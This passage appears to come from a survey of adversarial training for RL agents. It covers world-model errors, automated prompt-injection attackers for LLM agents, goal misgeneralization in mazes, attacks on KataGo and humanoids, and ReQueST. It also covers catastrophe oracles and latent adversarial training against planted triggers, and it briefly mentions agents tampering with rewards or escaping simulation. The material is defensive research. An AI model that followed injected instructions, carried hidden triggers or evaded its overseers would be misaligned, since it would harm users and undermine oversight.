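The new model improved decisions. In each of 200 difficult scenes, two driving systems proposed one path each, and only one path succeeded. Using the new model to choose between them gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the new model favored braking at every decision point after the dummy started to cross, while Vista did so at 30% of them. A human drove the van, and the models only compared possible actions. These experiments support using accident videos to predict consequences, but they did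 not include training a driving policy, so they did not test the effect on reinforcement learning.

### An adversary that exploits the simulator's errors

Scenarios with physical errors become more common when a generator searches for failures. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 contains an error that always causes a crash, such as a car appearing from nowhere, and the agent crashes in one in 10,000 of the others. Under random sampling, 0.1% of training scenarios would contain the error. If the generator kept only crashes, about 91% would.

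If exploiting a simulator error earns the adversary the same reward as exposing a real weakness in the agent, training does not favor the real weakness. The agent may also exploit simulator errors, for example by learning a maneuver that works only because the world model lets vehicles pass through each other. Better control over the scene does not solve this problem. The model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* can make a vehicle follow a user-specified path, and the vehicle's sideways movement closely matches the request. If an adversary requested an impossible path, this accuracy could make the impossible event look convincing.

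*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes checks on the data used to train a world model. Physics simulators provide collisions with consistent motion but cover only a limited range of traffic situations, so the researchers also use a video generator. They start from 10,000 driving clips and combine different roads, weather, hazards and reactions. They check each written request to the generator for consistency, including reaction time, braking distance and whether objects block the view correctly, and repair those that fail. They then inspect the generated videos and remove poor ones.

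Such checks can remove many errors from the training data, but an adversary searches the finished world model, which may have errors that did not appear in any of those videos. Engineers could use a conventional simulator to rerun the failures the adversary finds, and discard any that do not recur. But this would also discard real hazards that the conventional simulator cannot represent, and representing such hazards was a main reason for using a world model.

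### Automated attackers for language-model agents

Language models can also be the agents in training. An agent that reads email, browses websites and uses software on someone's behalf is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read. The agent may follow those instructions instead of the user's. A hazard generator for such an agent writes the attacker's instructions.

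Developers can train the agent against an automated attacker as follows:

1. Give the agent an ordinary task in an isolated copy of its software environment.
2. Have an attacking language model write text for a place that an outsider could control, such as an incoming message.
3. Run the agent and record whether it completes the user's task and whether it takes the action the attacker wanted.
4. Reward the attacker for causing that action, and reward the agent for completing the task without taking it.
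5. Repeat with the updated agent and attacker.

This is similar to RARL, except that the adversary uses text instead of physical forces. Text removes part of the simulation problem, since a test inbox can contain exactly the same words as a real one. The surrounding accounts, tools and permissions still have to resemble the real ones, and the program has to detect harmful actions.

The agent's reward has to include completing the user's task, or the agent could resist every attack by ignoring all messages. As with physical adversaries, training against several attackers or replaying older attacks would make the agent less likely to overfit to one pattern of attack.

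To measure robustness, developers can freeze the trained agent and train a new attacker against it, as Pinto and colleagues did with their simulated robots. They also need to account for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

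## Whether training on generated hazards protects against others

A language-model agent trained against an automated attacker will face attacks it didn't see in training, and a robot trained against simulated pushes will face hazards unlike those pushes. If training on generated hazards protected only against those same hazards, engineers would still have to anticipate every danger.

### From disturbances to unforeseen hazards

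Pinto and colleagues made the hopeful case when they introduced RARL. Their argument has four steps:

1. Differences between the simulator and the world act on the robot like extra forces.
2. A learned adversary finds the most harmful forces.
3. A robot that withstands the most harmful forces withstands all the others.
4. The robot will therefore withstand differences that nobody listed.

Differences between training and test conditions often act like forces. An adversary that can push hard enough in the right places can imitate ice or a heavy load, which fits RARL's better results when mass and friction changed.

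Training a robot against pushes does not prepare it for a tilt sensor that reports a lean of 10 degrees when the robot is upright. A push could cause the same motion that the false reading causes, but the sensor would report that motion correctly, so the robot would get no practice at handling false readings.

Practice against pushes can even make false readings more dangerous. Suppose the robot corrects a fraction k of the lean that its sensor reports, so that

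next lean = lean − k · (reported lean) + push.

Suppose a robot corrects a fraction k of its measured lean at each step. Under a steady push of 1 degree per step, it settles at a lean of 1/k degrees, which is 1 degree if k = 1 and 5 degrees if k = 0.2. Training against pushes therefore favors k = 1, but that setting makes the robot more vulnerable to false readings. A single false reading of 10 degrees makes an upright robot tip itself by 10k degrees, which is 10 degrees if k = 1 and only 2 if k = 0.2.

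Engineers could add an adversary that alters sensor readings, like the attacks that Advis and TCRL defend against. But they would then be listing kinds of hazard again, and the argument was that they wouldn't need to.

Whether the adversary finds the most harmful forces depends on how well its training goes. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on adversarial training for humanoid robots, points out that a zero-sum adversary may stop improving while it is still weak, and that the robot then overfits to it. The paper instead gives the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures.

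The remaining claim, that withstanding the worst means withstanding everything, is true by definition within the set D of permitted disturbances:

J(μ, d) ≥ min over d′ in D of J(μ, d′), for every d in D,

where J(μ, d) is the return of policy μ under disturbance d. The inequality gives no information about disturbances outside D. It also guarantees only the lowest return, so if the worst push stops the robot from walking at all, the guarantee for gentler pushes is no better.

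Training against pushes can still protect a robot from causes of disturbance that nobody foresaw, as long as its adversary could produce the same kind of disturbance. For example, if the adversary has already made the robot's feet slide, the designers don't have to foresee a spilled drink.

### Mazes that reveal a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare scenarios that reveal the true goal can become in training before an agent fails to learn that goal. They studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their tasks, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner of most training mazes. In those mazes, pursuing the *proxy goal* of reaching the corner earns as much as pursuing the true goal of reaching the cheese. The two goals earn different rewards only in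 *distinguishing* mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere.

In a second task, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In a third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key makes sense. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that gathers every key wastes time.

Distinguishing mazes made up between 10% and 0.001% of the training distribution, or were left out entirely. The researchers compared domain randomization with level replay and with ACCEL, which also edits stored mazes. They ran level replay and ACCEL with two measures of regret. *Estimated regret* is the best return the agent has achieved in a maze minus its latest average return there. *Exact regret* replaces the agent's best return with the best possible return, which a program calculated from the maze's layout.

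They then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. Agents trained with domain randomization followed the proxy goal in these mazes unless distinguishing mazes made up at least about 10% of the training mazes in the corner and chest tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. Below those levels, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes.

Regret-based methods usually learned the true goal even when distinguishing mazes were rarer. In the corner task, all of them did so when these mazes made up 1% of new ones. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. At 0.001%, judging by the training settings, it drew only about 16 distinguishing mazes among 1.6 million new ones in each cheese task. Edits to the walls or the mouse's starting position then produced many more from those few.

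Exact regret is seldom available outside such simple tasks, and the results with estimated regret were weaker. Level replay with the estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods. In the chest task, ACCEL with the estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate was a poor guide to which mazes the agent should practice.

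In the dish task, extending domain randomization from 200 million training steps to 1.5 billion did not close the gap. The agent gradually learned the true goal at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

The thresholds also depend on details of the task, so 1% or 10% may not be enough elsewhere. The agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

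### Why zero is different

Level replay failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, because it had none to repeat. ACCEL also failed in the main experiments, because its edits moved the walls and the mouse but never the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried edits that put the cheese in a random place. With either measure of regret, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes even when the original distribution had none, and it could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. Another version of ACCEL, whose last edit placed the cheese according to the original proportions, did worse than the main version because that edit usually turned a copy of a distinguishing maze back into an ordinary one.

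Mazes with the cheese away from the corner were a rare hazard when their frequency was 0.001% and an excluded hazard when it was zero. Regret-guided editing could reach the excluded mazes only if someone had allowed the cheese to move, but this did not require predicting that the mouse would learn to go to the corner. The method therefore requires engineers to foresee what can vary, which is easier than foreseeing what will go wrong.

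An additional experiment tested transfer more directly. In training, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only in a small region around the corner, while in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Domain randomization did poorly for every region size. The regret-based methods presented the distinguishing mazes more often, and in some cases their agents learned to find the cheese wherever it was. Practice on mild versions of the hazard therefore sometimes protected against stronger ones. It may still leave gaps, because some agents in the main experiments had blind spots when tested on 122 cheese positions in one layout.

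### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within ε of the best achievable value of its objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if distinguishing mazes make up a share α ≤ ε of training, some policy that always pursues the proxy goal is within ε of the best achievable average return. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, ignoring the cheese in every distinguishing maze lowers average return by at most 0.001. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy.

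Minimizing worst-case regret rules this out. In their setting the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal in every maze and have a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has

regret under any mix of mazes ≤ ε.

The agent's return after deployment is therefore within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it meets. If the agent cannot see everything, the bound is looser by the regret that no single policy could avoid.

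The method assumes that training can present distinguishing mazes once the program identifies them, and that the reward in those mazes favors the true goal. Both assumptions held in the experiments because the researchers built the mazes and the reward. The guarantee covers hazards that nobody has noticed, but only those within the simulator's scenario space.

An objective based on the lowest return has no such guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained designers to minimize the agent's return in the corner task. With most training mixes, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

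### New attackers against defended robots

A more demanding test is to train an agent against one attacker and then let a new attacker search for weaknesses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with simulated humanoids in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained through self-play, against earlier versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million steps, which should have made it robust.

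The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and seeing them made the runner fall over without any contact. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. Like the false tilt reading, this attack worked through the robot's observations, but here they were all accurate.

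After the runner trained further against the new blocker, the blocker's win rate fell to about 10%. The researchers then trained a second blocker against the improved runner. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, winning at least as often as the first blocker had before the runner's extra training. The extra training therefore made the runner no safer against a blocker trained specifically to beat it.

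A runner that trained only against the new blocker also lost its ability to play against the normal one. Even when training mixed the two, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues still considered the approach promising because the defense had forced the attacker to use physical contact instead of confusing the runner. They suggested training against a growing pool of opponents.

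### Three attempts to defend Go programs

The humanoids were not especially capable, which might explain their weaknesses. Go programs are a better test because they play far above human level. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. Their *cyclic attack* leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluates as safe until the attacker captures it. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

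Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- *Training on listed positions.* KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the cyclic attack.
- *Repeated attack and defense.* The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker.
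- *A different network.* They replaced KataGo's usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

The first two defenses worked against known attacks. After training on listed positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had practiced with. But new attackers found ways to win. The results depended on how much KataGo searched before each move:

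| Defense | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Listed positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Listed positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Listed positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
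| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbids.

The new cyclic attacks differed from the old ones mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A person would see these as variations on one trick, with roughly the same defense. KataGo learned to counter the versions it had trained against but did not learn the general idea. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that this robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

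The defenses did make attacks harder. The new cyclic attacker won 81% of games against KataGo with a moderate search, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. According to *Beyond the Board*, a retrained attacker's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% to 27% when the program searched longer. But training an attacker still took much less computation than training its target. The gift attacker took about 6% as much, and the attacker from the last round took 26%.

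Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against enough different attacks might produce a robust program. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defense. They therefore recommend developing faster ways to find varied attacks, and training methods that maintain many strategies at once.

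Later work follows the second suggestion. *PoolFlip* (2025) trained programs to defend computer systems and found that a defender trained against one fixed attacker typically failed against others. Its method trains each new defender against a mix of opponents drawn from a growing pool.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a more positive result in a game where players collect coins. Policies from two of its training methods earned high scores against two kinds of learned attack. Both attacks were variants of the approach that produced the policies, so this tests protection against new attackers more than against new kinds of attack. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that most existing defenses suit particular types of attack.

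### Accidents and attacks

Unforeseen accidents may defeat an agent less often than these failures against new attackers suggest. An attacker plays against the frozen agent millions of times and keeps whatever works, whereas ice forms on a pavement regardless of the robot's weaknesses. If an agent failed in one scenario out of a million, a good search could produce that failure every time, while ordinary use would rarely do so.

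Gleave and colleagues compared the trained blocker, which won 86% of games, with one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. These two were also unfamiliar to the runner, but each won less than 1% of games, so the trained blocker's success was due to the search and not to unfamiliarity alone. In a penalty-kick game, however, untrained opponents like these won 30 to 50% of the time against some agents, so unfamiliar behavior can sometimes be a serious problem even without any search.

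Transfer has generally been better to conditions that were not optimized against the agent. ACCEL's walker sometimes climbed stairs without having trained on them, and QARL's robots coped better with changed mass and friction. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that updating the attacker during training narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

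*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which selects difficult combinations of opponent and environment for training. Samvelyan reports that the method makes agents more robust and general. The tests included human-designed laser-tag arenas and Formula 1 tracks, none of which were used in training.

Most of these results fit the explanation that practice carries over when the new hazard requires a response the agent has already learned. Stairs and rough ground both require careful foot placement, and a slippery floor and a push to the foot both require the robot to recover its balance. A false sensor reading and the blocker that tripped the runner each required a different response. In Ma and colleagues' driving experiments, most forms of adversarial training likewise failed to make the car safer when its steering became slower.

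The cyclic attacks complicate this explanation, because the correct response barely changes from one version to the next. KataGo apparently had not learned a concept of a ring that covered all of them. Engineers therefore have to test which hazards an agent's practice covers, because they cannot predict it from which hazards seem alike to them.

### What a fair test would hold out

Most tests of generalization hold out particular scenarios, such as new mazes from the same generator. Testing protection against unanticipated hazards requires holding out a whole kind of hazard, so that no parameter range, permitted edit or adversary's action can produce it in training. The designers also should not use it to choose settings or decide when to stop training, since that would let knowledge of the hazard influence the agent indirectly.

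Engineers who can simulate pushes, slippery floors and false sensor readings could train a robot adversarially on two of these hazards and test it on the third, then repeat the procedure with each of the others left out. They would need at least two other robots for comparison. One trained with random disturbances would show how much the adversarial search added, and one trained on the left-out hazard would show how well a robot could do. If these two survive 20% and 80% of sensor faults, and the adversarially trained robot survives 30%, its training has closed one-sixth of the gap between them.

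Tests should include the held-out hazard in both ordinary and deliberately searched forms. Random sensor faults approximate an accident, while faults chosen by a new attacker show how bad such faults could get. Engineers have to tune that attacker to the finished robot. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one type of attacker against each of six defenses and found that the settings that worked best against one defense often failed against others, so an attacker borrowed from another experiment can make a weak defense look strong. The researchers also recommend reporting the lowest return or the CVaR over all attackers, because an average over many weak attackers would hide the effect of a strong one.

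A search should also look for more than one failure. Samvelyan describes MADRID, which tests trained football-playing agents. It divides the field into 160 areas and, for each area the ball can be in, keeps the situation with the highest estimated regret. This way, a single severe weakness doesn't keep the search from recording others.

The main limit on testing this protection is the number of kinds of hazard tested. Thousands of sensor faults still count as one kind. If a robot passes tests on ten kinds drawn at random from all those it will ever face, as many as 26% of all kinds could still make it fail, at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Nobody can make such a random draw, because testers can only include hazards that somebody has thought of. Those hazards are probably closer to the ones in training than hazards nobody has thought of, so even a careful test is likely to overstate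 the protection.

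## Hazards the simulator cannot produce or the reward does not penalize

Testers can hold out a kind of hazard only if they can produce it and recognize the harm it does. Training has the same two requirements, and the generator also has to choose the hazard. The walking robot can therefore miss a hazard in three ways:

| Gap | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator lacks the event | The ground is rigid, so the robot's foot never sinks into mud | A simulator with soft ground, a world model trained on recordings of mud, or practice on real ground |
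| The generator never tries the event | Gusts can come from behind, but the adversary only ever pushes from the side | Wider ranges, edits that change more features, or random draws alongside the search |
| The reward does not register the harm | The shortest route across a garden goes through a flower bed, and trampling it costs nothing | A corrected reward, separate safety labels, or people who judge the behavior |

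Fixing one gap seldom helps with another. Making the simulated flowers more realistic would not stop the robot from trampling them if the reward does not penalize it. Similarly, the robot would get no practice in mud from a larger penalty for falling if the simulator cannot produce mud. Events that the simulator can produce but training has not tried can be the easiest to add. In the cheese mazes, letting ACCEL's edits move the cheese was enough.

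### Harm that costs the agent nothing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) classifies side effects, such as trampled flowers, as accidents caused by a wrong objective. More training does not correct this kind of accident, and a hazard generator can make it worse.

Suppose the robot earns 100 points for crossing the garden through the flower bed and 97 for walking around it. An adversary rewarded for low returns scores higher when the robot walks around, so it gains nothing by luring the robot into the flowers. If scenarios are scored by regret instead, a robot that walks around has a regret of 3 and one that tramples the flowers has none, so the generator would keep presenting the garden to the first robot until it learned to cut through the flower bed.

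A 20-point penalty for trampling reverses this. The shortcut now returns 80, so the trampling robot has a regret of 17, and the same generator keeps producing flower beds until the robot walks around them. The generator needs no change, but someone has to think of penalizing trampled flowers.

Engineers can also keep safety separate from reward. CARL, the cautious planner that Zhang and colleagues tested on poles of unfamiliar length, comes in two versions. One avoids actions that might lead to a low reward. That version would let a car cut a corner with its wheels on the curb, if doing so earned a high reward. The other version also learns from labels that mark each training state as safe or catastrophic, and it scores a sequence of actions A as

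R(A) − λ · g(A),

where R(A) is the average predicted reward, g(A) is the predicted probability of catastrophe summed along the path, and λ sets how much safety counts. If the shortcut scores 100 with g = 0.3 and the detour scores 97 with g = 0, any λ above 10 favors the detour. But the labels have to exist for every state in training, and whoever writes the labeling rule can overlook the flowers just as easily as whoever wrote the reward.

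### Asking people about imagined behavior

A person who watched the robot cross the garden would probably object to the trampling without having listed it beforehand. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a way to collect such judgments before the agent acts on a learned reward. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record some behavior in the environment, and train a model that predicts how states follow from actions.
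2. Use this model to invent short stretches of behavior.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and convert their average prediction into a reward.
5. Repeat until the person is satisfied, then let the agent plan with the learned model and reward.

Random inventions would waste the person's time, so the program searches for four kinds of behavior: behavior on which the networks disagree, behavior with a high predicted reward, behavior with a low predicted reward, and behavior unlike anything already labeled. The search for high predicted reward matters most for the flower bed. If the learned reward ignores flowers, this search will tend to produce a robot trampling them, which the person can then mark as unsafe. An adversary that looks for low returns searches in the opposite direction.

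Each search maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where τ is the invented behavior, J is one of the four scores, p is its probability under the learned model, and λ here controls realism. A low λ permits stranger inventions. These can expose more, but people may not understand them. In a car racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when they allowed only behavior that the model considered possible.

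One experiment tested the safety of ReQueST in a simple navigation task. In training, the agent started in one corner and the trap lay near the opposite corner, where it rarely went. In the test, it started beside the trap. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for real behavior learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

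The comparison favors ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a check in which freely invented questions should do best, and ReQueST could ask about any position on the map. Asking about random positions also worked, though it took more questions. Programs that always gave the correct label stood in for people. The first step can also cause harm, because the experiments recorded random exploration, which may lead into danger. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, and note that one recording can serve many later tasks.

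### ReQueST with human judges

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to avoid danger, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict the next image. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve for each to show how good the behavior was at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random behavior, and the other 200 showed behavior with a very high or very low learned reward.

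In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors' mistakes caused all of them. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, the finished agent was about as safe. It ate two apples on average. The ordinary agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on.

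In a second version, the reward did not penalize harm. The agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena, and the ordinary agent learned to push them apart. Its reward then stayed high until the end of the episode, whether or not it ate apples. An adversary searching for low reward would have found nothing wrong with this behavior. Only ReQueST's agents could do the task, because their reward came from people watching the clips instead of from the blocks.

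The contractors' instructions told them to draw negative values near the edge or a block, so they did not discover these hazards themselves. The experiment shows that people can teach an agent about a known hazard without letting it cause harm, but it does not test whether they would notice a hazard that nobody had mentioned.

Rahtz and colleagues list further limits. Some tasks, such as helicopter flight, have too few experts to supply safe recordings. The method also relies to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe, like the ground close to a cliff. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such state, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Future systems might also tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognize. Finally, the clips come from a learned model, so they will not show mud unless the model has learned about mud or something similar.

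### What a search that finds nothing proves

If an agent fails with probability p per episode, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 random episodes without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below about one in a million, they need three million episodes without a failure.

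This bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the test scenarios. Suppose that no scenario in the test is more than w times as common in real use, and that a share m of real episodes involves scenarios that the test could never draw. The bound for real use is then about

m + 3w/n.

With three million episodes, w = 10 and m = 0.1%, the second term is 0.001%, so the total is 0.101%. Further testing can reduce only the 0.001%. If the simulator lacks mud, the share of real episodes with mud is part of m, and the test gives no information about it. The bound also covers only what the testers record as failures, so a robot that tramples flowers in every episode could still pass if they don't record trampling as a failure.

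Choosing among several tested agents also weakens the bound. An agent with a true failure rate of 3/n still has a 5% chance of passing, so engineers who test 20 such agents can expect one to pass by luck.

Even a low failure rate can make a failure likely over long use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on preventing rare unacceptable behavior in AI systems, assumes nothing is known about an agent before testing, so every failure rate is equally likely. If the agent completes n test steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next k steps is k/(k + n + 1). After a million test steps without a failure, that probability is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million. The starting assumption is pessimistic for most engineered systems, but the result explains why testing has to last much longer than the use it is meant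 to cover.

An adversarial search that finds no failures does not by itself put an upper bound on the failure rate. Its episodes are neither independent nor drawn from the nominal distribution, and a million of them may be slight variations of the same side wind. If the search samples from a proposal distribution with known probabilities, engineers can use importance weights to estimate the failure rate, provided the proposal covers the failures. Otherwise, they need to know how often the search finds a failure when one exists. If each independent search had at least a 50% chance of finding an existing failure, the chance that five searches would all miss it would be at most about 3%. Engineers could measure how often the search succeeds by planting weaknesses in the agent and counting how many the adversary finds, but the result would apply to other weaknesses only if they were as easy to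 find as the planted ones.

### Christiano's catastrophe oracle

Some events are so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable, and no number of clean random episodes can rule them out. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, calls such an event a catastrophe and proposes a way to train against it. During training, an *oracle* can judge any record of observations and actions, including an invented one. For a simple system, the oracle could be a person who reviews the records. It should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and the observations were ones it could reasonably be expected to handle. Before each real episode, training then runs this loop:

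1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
3. If none is, go ahead with the real episode.

A competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections, but the search is far too large, since even 100 yes-or-no settings give about 10³⁰ environments. Christiano therefore considers replacing the search with an adversary that acts as the environment. The adversary gains 1 point when the oracle labels the result catastrophic and loses 1 otherwise, and the real episode begins only after the adversary has failed a set number of times. Because its reward depends on the oracle, the adversary could learn to lead the robot through the flowers. Christiano thinks the approach has serious problems and cannot work on its own, but could be combined with others.

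An adversary helps prevent rare failures only if the oracle can already judge actions. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the problem of aligning AI into judging whether an action was good and preventing rare catastrophic failures. Christiano notes that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, and suggests that the judge should then be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

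One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that his method assumes some policy can avoid catastrophe in every environment. No such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, because some environment will produce the terrible outcome regardless of the agent's actions. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem by requiring a terrible decision and plausible observations. The oracle then has to decide whether the agent could have known that its action would cause harm, which is harder than recognizing a crash.

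Another comment questioned whether the extra training is necessary, since an agent that reliably tries to help people and accepts correction might know enough to avoid catastrophes anyway. But good behavior in ordinary training guarantees little about behavior under different conditions, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues.

*Online Learning 2*, an essay that develops the idea mathematically, describes two more difficulties. The trainers may not know the distribution of situations the agent will face. Failures in training also have to stay inside the simulation, because an agent that could escape it would make the training itself dangerous.

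### Training on descriptions of hazards

An adversary may be able to identify a dangerous situation without being able to produce it. Christiano's example is an agent that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but the adversary cannot find them, so no training input would trigger the misbehavior. The adversary could still describe the input as "text that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

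Christiano proposed letting the adversary supply such descriptions, which he calls *pseudo-inputs*. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns this into a procedure:

1. Ask a more capable overseer, such as a version of the agent working with people, for a description of a situation in which the agent is likely to behave unacceptably.
2. Have the overseer estimate how likely a real situation is to fit the description, and how likely the agent would be to behave unacceptably if it did.
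3. Penalize the agent by the product of the two probabilities.

For the robot, the description might be "the ground gives way underfoot". If this happens in one real episode in 1,000, and the robot would then do something unacceptable 20% of the time, the penalty is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Weighting by probability also limits the effect of far-fetched descriptions. Descriptions must still be restricted, because no agent could behave well in "a situation in which the agent does something terrible".

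The estimate in step 2 is the hard part because nobody runs the agent in the described situation. The overseer would have to predict the behavior from the agent's internal workings, and current methods for interpreting neural networks may not be good enough for this. In the mud case, the overseer would also have to know roughly what the robot's sensors would report as the foot sank. A description can therefore make up for the simulator's inability to produce the event only if the overseer understands mud better than the simulator models it.

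An overseer built from the agent may also share its faults. The essay proposes using an earlier version that the trainers still trust. If that version finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for where the problem began, and training can restart from just before then. With 1,000 saved versions, a binary search needs about ten checks. This works only if the trainers catch the problem while they still have an overseer able to recognize it.

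*Latent adversarial training* also removes the need for the description. Suppose the first layers of a network compute f(x) from an input x, and the remaining layers compute the output g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training alters the input, which gives g(f(x + δ)), while latent adversarial training alters the internal values, which gives g(f(x) + δ). The altered values may resemble those that a hazardous input would cause, even if nobody can construct that input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method to remove planted triggers for bad behavior and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training, and they call it promising. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the alterations at particular harmful behaviors. Both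 versions need a training objective that penalizes the bad output, so they would still not discourage trampling the flowers.

### Caution, help and repairs

A robot can respond to an unfamiliar situation without knowing what the hazard is. CARL trains several models to predict what will happen next, and their predictions mostly agree in familiar conditions but tend to diverge in new ones. The version that avoids low rewards scores each plan by the CVaR of its predicted returns at α = 50%, so on unfamiliar ground it tends to choose a slow, predictable gait over a fast one whose predicted returns vary widely. As the robot collects experience there, it updates the models, their predictions converge, and the robot can speed up.

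Zhang and colleagues report higher rewards and fewer catastrophic failures than with other adaptation methods when the agent had to drive a wider car, balance a longer pole, run with a different joint disabled or handle larger balls. These conditions all closely resemble those in training. In less familiar conditions, the models' predictions could agree and all be wrong. The models would also give no warning before the robot stepped on a familiar flower bed, because they can accurately predict what happens when it does.

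The same disagreement could prompt the robot to stop and ask a person for help. If the robot checks once a second and 1% of checks raise a false alarm, it will ask for help 36 times an hour. A less sensitive alarm, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, would make it ask only about once every 28 hours, but the robot would also miss more real hazards. A robot at the edge of a muddy field can usually wait for an answer, but one hit by a gust may topple before anyone replies. Christiano's method assumes that the agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode.

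To catch harm that the reward omits, the robot would have to estimate its uncertainty about the reward as well as about what will happen. ReQueST's networks could be used to measure uncertainty about the reward, because their predictions differ on behavior that the labels leave ambiguous. Reddy and colleagues use that disagreement to choose questions before the agent is deployed, but the agent could also use it to decide when to ask questions afterward.

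After an incident, engineers can work out why training missed the hazard. If the robot sank into mud, they need to add soft ground to the simulator. If a gust came from a direction the adversary never used, they need to change what the adversary may do. If the robot trampled flowers, they need to correct the reward. Then they can generate variations of the incident and retrain.

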